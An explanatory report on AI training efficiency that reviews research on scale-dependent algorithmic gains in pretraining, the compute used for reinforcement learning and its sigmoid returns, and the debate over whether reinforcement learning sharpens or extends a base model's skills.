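The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. At these values, halving the avoidable error takes about 31,000 times as much compute with the LSTM and about 1,700 times as much with the Transformer. If the two designs perform equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP, halving the error takes 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with the LSTM and 1.7 × 10¹⁸ with the Transformer, so the Transformer is then 18 times as efficient. After another halving, it is more than 300 times as efficient, with no change to either design.

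In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target became harder. The refinements made since 2017 barely changed the exponent, which was 0.089 for a Transformer without them.

The second large gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended that developers put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used their Chinchilla model to show that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the older rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The MIT group's formulas for the newer rule give about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The newer rule would match the older one's result with 3.7 times less compute, and its advantage grows with scale.

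At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, the whole reconstruction is

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (parameters and tokens) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360.

Measured in orders of magnitude, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain is perhaps 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would bring over ten years.

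*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern from separate experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5, compared with 10 to 50 or more for the Transformer at large scale.

### How far to trust the 88 percent

The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure for 2023 extends the fitted curves by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents can change the total greatly. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction changes the total from 3,360 to 485 or 35,860. The total in the first version of the paper was 6,930. The share due to scale-dependent changes is more stable and remained above half in all of these tests. However, researchers have spent years learning how to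 scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might perform closer to a Transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test many methods from DeepSeek-V3 and the Chinese model Kimi K2, as an online comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, points out. Their study stops at 2023, but the omission matters when applying its conclusions to current models.

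The reconstruction uses a constant factor of two for mixture-of-experts designs. However, *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of more than 300 trained models, finds that their advantage over dense models grows with compute, and reports a gain of more than sevenfold for a model with 17.5 billion parameters. Accounting for this growth would strengthen the case for scale-dependence.

Above all, the 88 percent leaves out data. All the models in the experiments were trained on the same dataset and measured by how well they predicted text from it. Another comment, *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*, points out that the benefits of better data are especially likely to show up on practical tasks, which such a measure misses. The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, but Fogelson, one of the paper's co-authors, says the group doesn't claim that data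 must account for the gap.

So the two studies don't contradict each other. Patel and Han compared data with recipes from 2019 onwards, when every recipe already used the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues held the data fixed and started in 2012, and most of the algorithmic gain they found comes from the switch to the Transformer, which happened before Patel and Han's comparison begins.

### Why algorithms and compute depend on each other

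If a better algorithm always halved the compute needed, its value wouldn't depend on how much compute a developer had. Cunningham and colleagues write this case as

**capability = A × T,**

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. For the opposite extreme they use

**capability = min(A, T) × T.**

Suppose A is 100 and T is 10. Capability is then 10 × 10, or 100, and better algorithms wouldn't raise it. Doubling compute to 20 raises capability to 400, because the developer has more compute and can also make better use of its existing algorithms. With compute fixed at T, capability can't exceed T², however good the algorithms become. In economists' terms, compute and algorithms have become complements, since having more of one makes the other more valuable.

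Real progress lies somewhere between these extremes. Cunningham and colleagues write that the MIT work shows "conclusively" that the first formula is wrong. That is too strong for an extrapolation from such small models, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Patel and Han think recipe research mainly made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and easing limits on memory and communication between chips. A multiplier measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP includes almost none of that benefit.

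Compute also helps researchers recognise good ideas. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a method that reduces how much a model must keep in memory. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major problem, so its value became clear only as models grew.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version of the MIT results to estimate how much progress depended on growing compute. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold as compute grew, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only about 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer.

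But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because companies were scaling up, which gave researchers a reason to look for such algorithms and the means to test them. If compute stopped growing, they might search for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. Compute for leading models has grown throughout the historical record, so the record can't rule out this explanation and is a poor guide to how much a lasting limit on compute would slow algorithmic progress.

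### What reasoning models inherit

Every reasoning model starts from a base model, so it benefits from improvements in pretraining, but the multipliers may not carry over. The MIT experiments used passages of 128 tokens, and Patel and Han used 2,048, while a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens or more before it answers. Methods that help a model use long texts would show little or no benefit in either experiment. Methods that make each token cheaper to generate wouldn't either, although they determine how long a chain of thought a developer can afford.

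The data result is equally uncertain for reasoning, because Patel and Han's benchmarks mostly test knowledge and simple understanding. Their ranking of datasets might change on hard mathematics. The code and scientific papers in the Pile did not improve its score on those benchmarks, but such text could well help a model that later learns to solve problems step by step.

Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably becomes more efficient with scale, though this is still uncertain, because a model must solve some problems before it can learn from its successes, and small models seem to stop improving much earlier than large ones. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves, but Forethought knows of no work that gives a clean formula for the efficiency gain at each amount of compute. Epoch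 AI also notes that capabilities rose in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. It argues that better data explain this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms, which need extra compute to produce extra gains.

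## How much compute reinforcement learning uses and what more of it buys

In reinforcement learning, each rollout token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter to write and, as in pretraining, another 6 to learn from. A rough formula is therefore

**RL compute ≈ 8 × active parameters × rollout tokens.**

It omits any separate model that scores the rollouts. Few developers publish token counts, so many known figures are in chip-hours, which measure how long the chips ran rather than how much arithmetic they did.

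### Known amounts

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the chip-hours for DeepSeek's R1 and its forerunner R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Epoch AI calculated the compute for Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning from details that Nvidia and Microsoft published. It took the increase in compute from o1 to o3 from a chart that OpenAI showed when it announced o3. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

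For a later DeepSeek model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives its figure only as a share of the pretraining cost. The figures for Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor, come second-hand from TBPN Digest's *Cursor's Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2 with RL fine-tuning* (2026) and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). The last row covers a model for Indian languages, described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026).

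| Model | Amount | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 H800-hours | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41,000 H800-hours, in addition to R1-Zero | 1.5% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours, about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | under 0.01% |
| OpenAI o3 | about 10 times o1 | – |
| Grok 4 | about 10 times Grok 3 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | all training after pretraining | over 10% |
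| Composer 2 (March 2026) | all of Cursor's own training | about 300% |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | all of Cursor's own training | about 570% |
| Indian-language model (October 2026) | 763 H200-hours | 2% of continued pretraining |

The figure for Phi-4-reasoning relies on Epoch AI's guess that the average rollout was 10,000 tokens long. It also leaves out the compute used to generate the rollouts, which would add a third. But the figure would still be tiny if it were wrong by a factor of ten. Both Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra had already been trained on worked solutions from other reasoning models, so they had less left to learn from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that the two models may therefore reveal little about models such as o1 and o3, which had no stronger model to copy.

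### The early estimate for R1 was too high

Before DeepSeek published its chip-hours, Ege Erdil estimated in Epoch AI's newsletter that R1's reinforcement learning had taken about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20 percent of the pretraining compute of its base model, DeepSeek-V3. This corresponded to about 2 trillion rollout tokens. For that many tokens and V3's 37 billion active parameters, the formula above also gives about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

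The published training hours rule out a total of 6 × 10²³ FLOP. R1-Zero trained for 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, or 101,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.664 million for V3's pretraining. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have done at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time. Adding the run for R1 itself raises the maximum to 5.1 × 10²³. The peak is twice as high for 8-bit numbers, but the two runs would have had to average 59 percent of that peak to reach 6 × 10²³, and V3's pretraining averaged 17 percent.

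If the chips did as much arithmetic per hour as in V3's pretraining, DeepSeek's two runs took about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 5 percent of pretraining. The chips probably did less, because a chip that generates text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. In smaller experiments by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of 80 chips generated rollouts and 16 trained the model, although generation accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP. Each generating chip therefore did about a twelfth as much arithmetic as each training chip. With the same split, and with training chips as efficient as in V3's pretraining, DeepSeek's runs would have taken about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.4 percent of pretraining. DeepSeek may have generated text more efficiently than that, so the true figure is probably between 1.4 and 5 percent.

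The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also puts R1's share at about 5 percent. Its total of 147,000 chip-hours includes 5,000 that DeepSeek used to create data for supervised fine-tuning. At the rental price of $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, the 147,000 hours would cost $294,000. That fits a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, quoted by Epoch AI. He wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on this stage was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions.

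### Larger shares since late 2025

When DeepSeek released V3.2, it argued that open models did badly on hard tasks partly because their developers used too little compute after pretraining. For V3.2, DeepSeek used more than 10 percent as much compute after pretraining as during it. If the comparison is with the original pretraining of V3, that is at least 266,000 chip-hours, or 1.8 times the total for R1. DeepSeek claims that V3.2 performs about as well as GPT-5. But the company also changed how the model handles long texts and built more than 1,800 new practice environments, so it's unclear how much the extra compute contributed.

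The 10 percent covers several models. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, programming and search, had them write training data for the final model, and then trained that model with reinforcement learning for thousands more steps. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar approach, except that the final model writes its own text and learns to match the probabilities the specialists assign to that text. In both cases, the final model's training run accounts for only part of the reinforcement learning that produced it.

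Cursor's shares are far larger. It built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to TBPN Digest, Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base and that the rest was reinforcement learning. But Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes further pretraining on code before the reinforcement learning, so three quarters is an upper limit for reinforcement learning's share. The same applies to the 85 percent that Handy AI reports for Composer 2.5, since *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the same two phases for that model. The figures still suggest that a company can use several times as much compute after the original pretraining as during it, at least if it starts from someone else's base model and concentrates on one kind of task. Cursor is now training a much larger successor from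 scratch with ten times as much total compute, according to its announcement *Composer 2.5*.

Reinforcement learning can also take a small share of training compute. Continued pretraining of the Indian-language model took about 35,000 chip-hours and supervised fine-tuning took 17,000, but the reinforcement learning run for the released version took only 763.

### A curve with a ceiling

How much a larger compute budget helps depends on how long scores keep rising. Khatri and colleagues, who did much of their work at Meta, used more than 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chip-hours to study this. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters that had already had supervised fine-tuning. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems, and a program checked the answers. The researchers held back 1,000 problems for testing and measured the pass rate, the share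 of attempts on them that were correct. Because the training set had only about 53,000 problems, a larger budget meant going through the same problems more times.

They found that the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

**pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)**

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches but never reaches. C is the compute spent so far, in chip-hours. C_mid is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises around that point.

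With the standard batch of 768 rollouts per step, A was 0.610, B was 1.92 and C_mid was 2,542 chip-hours. Suppose the model starts with a pass rate of 0.30, an invented value. After 10,000 chip-hours, (2,542 / 10,000)^1.92 is 0.072. The pass rate is then 0.30 + 0.31 / 1.072, or 0.59. A batch of 2,048 rollouts had a higher ceiling of 0.645, but its B was 1.70 and its C_mid was 10,909. With the same starting value, the two curves compare as follows:

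| Chip-hours | Pass rate, batch of 768 | Pass rate, batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

A developer who stopped at 20,000 chip-hours would choose the smaller batch, but the larger batch overtakes it at around 38,000. The returns also shrink quickly. For the larger batch, doubling compute from 10,000 to 20,000 chip-hours adds 9 points, while doubling it from 50,000 to 100,000 adds fewer than 2.

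Khatri and colleagues tested the sigmoid curve on a run of 100,000 chip-hours with the larger batch. When they fitted it to the first half of the run, it closely predicted the second half. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, did much worse when fitted to the same data. It predicted that the pass rate would eventually approach 100 percent, but the rate levelled off near 65 percent. This is good evidence for the sigmoid, although the test covered only one doubling of compute.

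The ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems, not to reinforcement learning in general. A higher pass rate on similar problems also doesn't guarantee better results on other kinds. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, while the pass rate on the held-back problems was still rising.

### What raises the ceiling and what only saves time

The study combined the choices that worked best into a recipe called ScaleRL and compared it with the researchers' own versions of four published recipes, including those for DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M1. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, 0.61. The DeepSeek version became unstable after about 6,000 chip-hours, as more rollouts reached the length limit before the model had finished. With a recipe like that, more compute can make the model worse. The comparison used one fairly small model, and the researchers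 ran it to develop their own recipe, so it doesn't show how well the other companies' full systems work.

Three changes to ScaleRL raised the ceiling clearly:

| Setting | Ceiling (A) | Midpoint (C_mid), chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Batch of 2,048 rollouts | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Longer rollouts, up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

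Three repeated runs of the standard recipe suggest a margin of error of about 0.02. Larger batches and longer rollouts raise the ceiling by more than that, but they also more than quadruple the compute needed to reach the midpoint. The larger model, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, had the highest ceiling. It also overtook the smaller model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, not counting the extra compute used to pretrain it.

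The loss function, which turns scores into changes to the parameters, also affected the ceiling. DAPO, a common choice, ignores a token once its probability has risen by more than a set limit. CISPO limits the weight of such a token but still learns from it. In the early experiments, CISPO had a much higher ceiling than DAPO, and changing DAPO's limit changed its ceiling.

Other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. These included how to average over rollouts of different lengths, how to scale the rewards and whether to penalise long answers. The largest gain in speed came from having the chips that generate rollouts work continuously and receive new parameters as soon as those were ready, so the chips spent less time idle.

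This difference affects how improvements convert into compute. A change that halves C_mid and leaves the rest of the curve the same has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 at every score. A change that raises the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 has no finite compute-equivalent gain at a target of 0.55, because the old method could not reach that score with any amount of compute. For targets below the old ceiling, the gain grows without limit as the target approaches 0.52.

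However, a choice that raises the ceiling in one recipe may not do so in another. When Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time from the complete ScaleRL recipe, all the versions reached the same ceiling within the margin of error. Going back from CISPO to DAPO now reduced only the speed, with B falling from 2.01 to 1.77. As with the pretraining recipes, effects measured one at a time overlap, so adding them together doesn't give their combined effect.

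### A rounding error worth nine points

The rise from 0.52 to 0.61 came from fixing a numerical fault in one of these early experiments. Developers usually run one program to write rollouts and another to train the model. The two programs do the same calculation with slightly different rounding, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training algorithm divides one probability by the other to calculate how far the model has changed since it wrote the rollout. If the writing program gives a token a probability of 0.010 and the training program gives it 0.011, the algorithm measures a 10 percent change in a model that hasn't changed.

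The developers of MiniMax-M1 had found that the mismatch was especially large in the model's last layer, which turns the earlier layers' output into a score for every possible next token. They addressed it by using 32-bit numbers for that layer's arithmetic in both programs. When Khatri and colleagues did the same, the ceiling rose by nine points.

In the complete recipe, whose loss function tolerates rounding errors better, the fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but helped the larger Scout model. The nine points therefore measure the damage from rounding in one particular setup. For a developer with that setup, though, fixing the last layer would have produced a gain that no increase in compute could.

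### Where to spend a fixed budget

A reinforcement learning budget can go into more problems, more attempts at each problem or more rounds of training. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this choice with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and about 120,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H200. They measured the budget in rollouts:

**total rollouts = problems per step × rollouts per problem × steps**

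Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning for 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. It could have used the same compute budget for 45 steps, with 32 problems per step and 32 rollouts per problem.

The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. On fairly easy problems, which the main model solved in 30 to 60 percent of attempts before training, the best number rose to about 512, and using 2,048 brought no gain over that. On hard problems, which the model solved at most once in 16 attempts, the best number levelled off earlier, and 512 rollouts gave worse results than a smaller number.

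On easy problems, more rollouts per problem mostly make the model more consistent. With few rollouts, training improves some answers at the expense of others, and a larger number spreads the progress more evenly. On hard problems, more rollouts help the model find a correct solution at all. If it succeeds in 1 percent of attempts, eight rollouts have an 8 percent chance of including a success, while 128 have a 72 percent chance. But if the model almost never succeeds, additional attempts are mostly wasted, and the compute is better used for further training steps on problems where the model is already making progress.

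Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of rollouts per problem barely mattered, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch fixed. Cheng and colleagues tried 8 to 2,048, so the two results are compatible. The number of problems per step had little effect on easy problems, but on hard ones it mattered almost as much as the number of rollouts. The size of the whole problem set mattered too. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to 512 rollouts per problem, but with 500 problems it levelled off at 256, and more rollouts led to overfitting.

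Checking the answers can also take a substantial part of the compute budget. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divided compute among generating rollouts, updating the model and scoring the results. When simple rules scored the answers, the best runs spent about 72 percent of the compute on updates. When a separate 7-billion-parameter model checked the reasoning, the best share for updates was about 44 percent, because the checking used part of the budget.

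These percentages are a weak guide to large training runs. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, with two rollouts per problem. The best split also depended on the measure of success. When success meant correct final answers, the runs that put the most compute into updates usually did best, even with the separate checking model. But the best results for the different reward methods ranged only from 69.8 to 71.4 percent on 500 test problems, and each score has a chance error of about 2 points. Wilhelm and Kao also compared model sizes on equal compute budgets, which give a larger model fewer rollouts and updates because it needs more compute per token. They found no size that was always best.

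Another option is to search for better solutions during training instead of training for longer. *DeepSearch* (2025) describes a method that builds a tree of partial solutions and explores its branches systematically. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the tree search improved the model faster than continued ordinary training, which brought only slow gains.

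### What is unknown about the leading companies

There is little public evidence on how much compute the largest reinforcement learning runs use. OpenAI's chart shows that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, but doesn't give either amount. Epoch AI thinks the chart counts only reasoning training, because an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute scored about 25 percent on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A model trained with so little compute in total would probably have scored much worse. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, estimate in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that Google used less than 5 percent as much compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro's later training as for its pretraining, and that the figure for Alibaba's Qwen models is around 5 percent. They don't explain how they arrived at these figures.

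In 2025, Epoch AI calculated that if reasoning compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months from about R1's level, it would catch up with the largest training runs by 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress might slow. Using the corrected, lower estimate for R1 would delay the catch-up by only two to six months because growth is so fast. Cursor's figures suggest that one smaller company has reached this stage, but there is no comparable evidence for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

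It is also unclear whether the sigmoid describes these companies' training. In the 100,000-hour run, B was 1.7, which means a model goes from 10 to 90 percent of its possible gain when compute increases 13-fold. OpenAI's chart covers an increase in compute of about 10,000-fold, and Epoch AI describes the company's curves as nearly straight on a logarithmic scale. Either OpenAI's curve is much less steep, or the company raised the ceiling along the way by changing the model, the problems or the length of the rollouts. Khatri and colleagues leave it to future work to find a law that covers model size, pretraining compute and training data.

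The published figures mostly cover final runs, so they also leave out much of the compute used for research. The experiments behind ScaleRL took four times as many chip-hours as its largest run, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a single test of a training method can take 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. For comparison, the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, took about 134,000 chip-hours (four weeks on 200 chips).

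Kourabi and Patel make a stronger claim for reinforcement learning. They write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that all the gains over 18 months came from later training rather than new pretraining. They cite no source for the shared base model. Even if they are right, some of the gains may have come from better problems and methods rather than more compute.

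## How far pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can add

If OpenAI got 18 months of progress out of one base model, as Kourabi and Patel claim, reinforcement learning can add a great deal to a strong base. Whether it can do the same for a weak one depends on what the training does. Some researchers think it only makes the model find solutions more often that the base model could already find occasionally. Others think it also leads to skills the base model didn't have. Developers should put extra compute into pretraining if they believe the first view, and into reinforcement learning if they believe the second.

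### What pass@k measures

Much of the dispute turns on the choice between two measures. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of at least one success is

**1 − (1 − p)^k.**

In a hypothetical test with two problems, a model solves problem A in 10 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it solves A in 90 percent of attempts and never solves B.

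| Attempts (k) | pass@k before | pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 50% |

The trained model looks more than seven times as good as it did before training when it gets one attempt, but it seems to have lost half of what it could do when it gets 256.

Researchers don't know p, so they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

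**pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),**

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random include no correct one. Three correct attempts out of 256 give a pass@1 of 1.2 percent and a pass@64 of 58 percent.

A high pass@256 is of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right. Also, no value of k in pass@k separates the problems a model can solve from the ones it can't. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, its pass@256 on that problem is only about 2.5 percent, but it would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 100,000 attempts.

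### Evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests on code and on problems with images gave similar results.

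The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and followed its scores:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

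A base model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest problems. They found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved in a set of grade-school mathematics, and for five of six on AIME. Reasoning and luck can still be hard to separate. One AIME solution that they print as a correct example uses the right method but makes two addition errors of 100 each, which happen to cancel.

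The decline in pass@256 is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning narrows a model's abilities than it first appears. Each step used 128 problems from a training set of only 2,000, so the model had gone through the set about 29 times by step 450. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by 3 on the test problems, so much of the later training was probably overfitting. After the shorter training, three of the six algorithms compared matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the same test, and all six beat it on an easier one. The decline therefore depends a lot on the training run. The finding that reinforcement learning adds little to pass@256 is better supported.

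*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports that finding with different evidence. A model with 1.5 billion parameters got 29 grade-school problems wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, but the base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. However, these problems are easy, and the paper also finds that longer training brought a modest gain in reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from better formatting.

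### Evidence for new skills

The opposing claim is that a model can learn to combine skills it already has into one it didn't have. Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), using functions that transform strings of text. A model that knows two functions separately has to learn to apply one to the result of the other, and the tests include deeper combinations than the training. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught their models new skills. The ProRL paper (2025) also claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands a model's reasoning boundaries.

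Later experiments agree that models can learn to combine skills but differ on what they must learn first. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters reached 10 percent accuracy in the hardest setting after supervised fine-tuning on combined tasks, and 37 percent when it was first taught the separate skills and then trained with reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen two-part problems during fine-tuning learned to solve problems of three to five parts, but models that had seen only the single parts didn't improve. The paper notes that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues.

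What reinforcement learning adds also depends on the training problems. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually did well on each but failed when a problem needed both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks helps with the separate skills, but practice on the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems instead of single problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40 to 69 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58 to 78 percent for one with 30 billion. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so they don't rule out that the base models could already solve such chains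 occasionally.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) argue in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that pass@k misses part of what reinforcement learning changes, because it records whether a model solved a problem but not how. In their task, the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After training, it could handle more numbers and build expressions with structures it had not seen in training, but it still struggled with some deep, lopsided structures.

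The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Suppose a solution needs three steps and the base model gets each one right in 4 percent of attempts. With 128 attempts it will easily find any single step, but it will get all three right together only about once in 16,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning makes the whole chain reliable, researchers can call that sharpening, because every step was already there, or a new skill, because nobody would have seen the base model complete the chain. The value of a base model depends on whether it succeeds often enough during training to give the algorithm something to reinforce.

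### A law that links the two stages

Most of these studies start from a finished base model, so they can't show what more pretraining would have changed. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied both pretraining and post-training in small language models trained to play chess. They could check every move with a program and control everything the models had seen.

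The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 52 billion tokens of human chess games. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, reinforcement learning trained them on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. Because reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, the 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning cover only four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

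Across these runs, the pass@1 on puzzles of medium difficulty followed

**R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref),**

with

**f(L) = a₁ + a₂ × e^(−a₃L)** and **g(N, T) = b₁ + b₂ log₁₀ T + b₃ log₁₀ N.**

R is pass@1 after reinforcement learning, and C is the compute used in that stage. C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ FLOP. L is the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting moves in human games it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. The a's and b's are constants fitted to the runs.

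Pretraining therefore affects the score through both f and g. The function f sets the score a model reaches with 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning. With the published constants of 0.031, 129.85 and 12.85, a loss of 0.50 gives a score of 24 percent and a loss of 0.45 gives 43 percent. The function g sets how many points each further tenfold increase in C adds. Ten times as many pretraining tokens raise that gain by 1.6 to 1.9 points, and ten times as many parameters raise it by 0.4 to 1.4, depending on which model size the researchers left out of the fit.

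Under this law, making up for weak pretraining takes a lot of reinforcement learning compute. If each tenfold increase in that compute added 5 points (an invented slope), closing the 19-point gap between the two losses would take 3.8 such increases, or about 6,300 times the compute.

The formula has no ceiling for C, but Shen and colleagues treat it only as an approximation to the steep middle part of the sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues found. When they left one run at a time out of the fit, the formula predicted the omitted run's scores with a typical error of 1.9 points. The error rose to 4.8 points when they left out the largest model size, so extrapolating to bigger models is risky.

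### How the best split changes with the budget

For each total budget, the researchers looked for the split between pretraining and reinforcement learning that gave the highest pass@1. With small budgets, nearly everything should go into pretraining, because a poorly pretrained model gains little from reinforcement learning. As the budget grows, further pretraining helps less and a larger share should go to reinforcement learning. For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent. The fitted law gives about 20 percent at 50 million parameters and 28 percent at 680 million. Splits fairly close to the best one do almost as well, so the exact percentages are less certain than the upward trend.

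The results differed for pass@16, which rose during reinforcement learning in the smallest model but stayed nearly flat in the larger ones and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining often raised pass@16 more than reinforcement learning with the same compute.

Shen and colleagues looked for the reason in the probabilities the models gave to individual moves. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5 percent into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured, which helps explain why pass@16 barely moved.

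The researchers describe the promoted moves as nearly absent before reinforcement learning. Many of them would count as present by the standard of Yue and colleagues, since a move with a probability of 4 percent turns up at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. A puzzle that needs several such moves in a row is much less likely to be solved in that many attempts, because the probabilities multiply, as in the three-step chain above.

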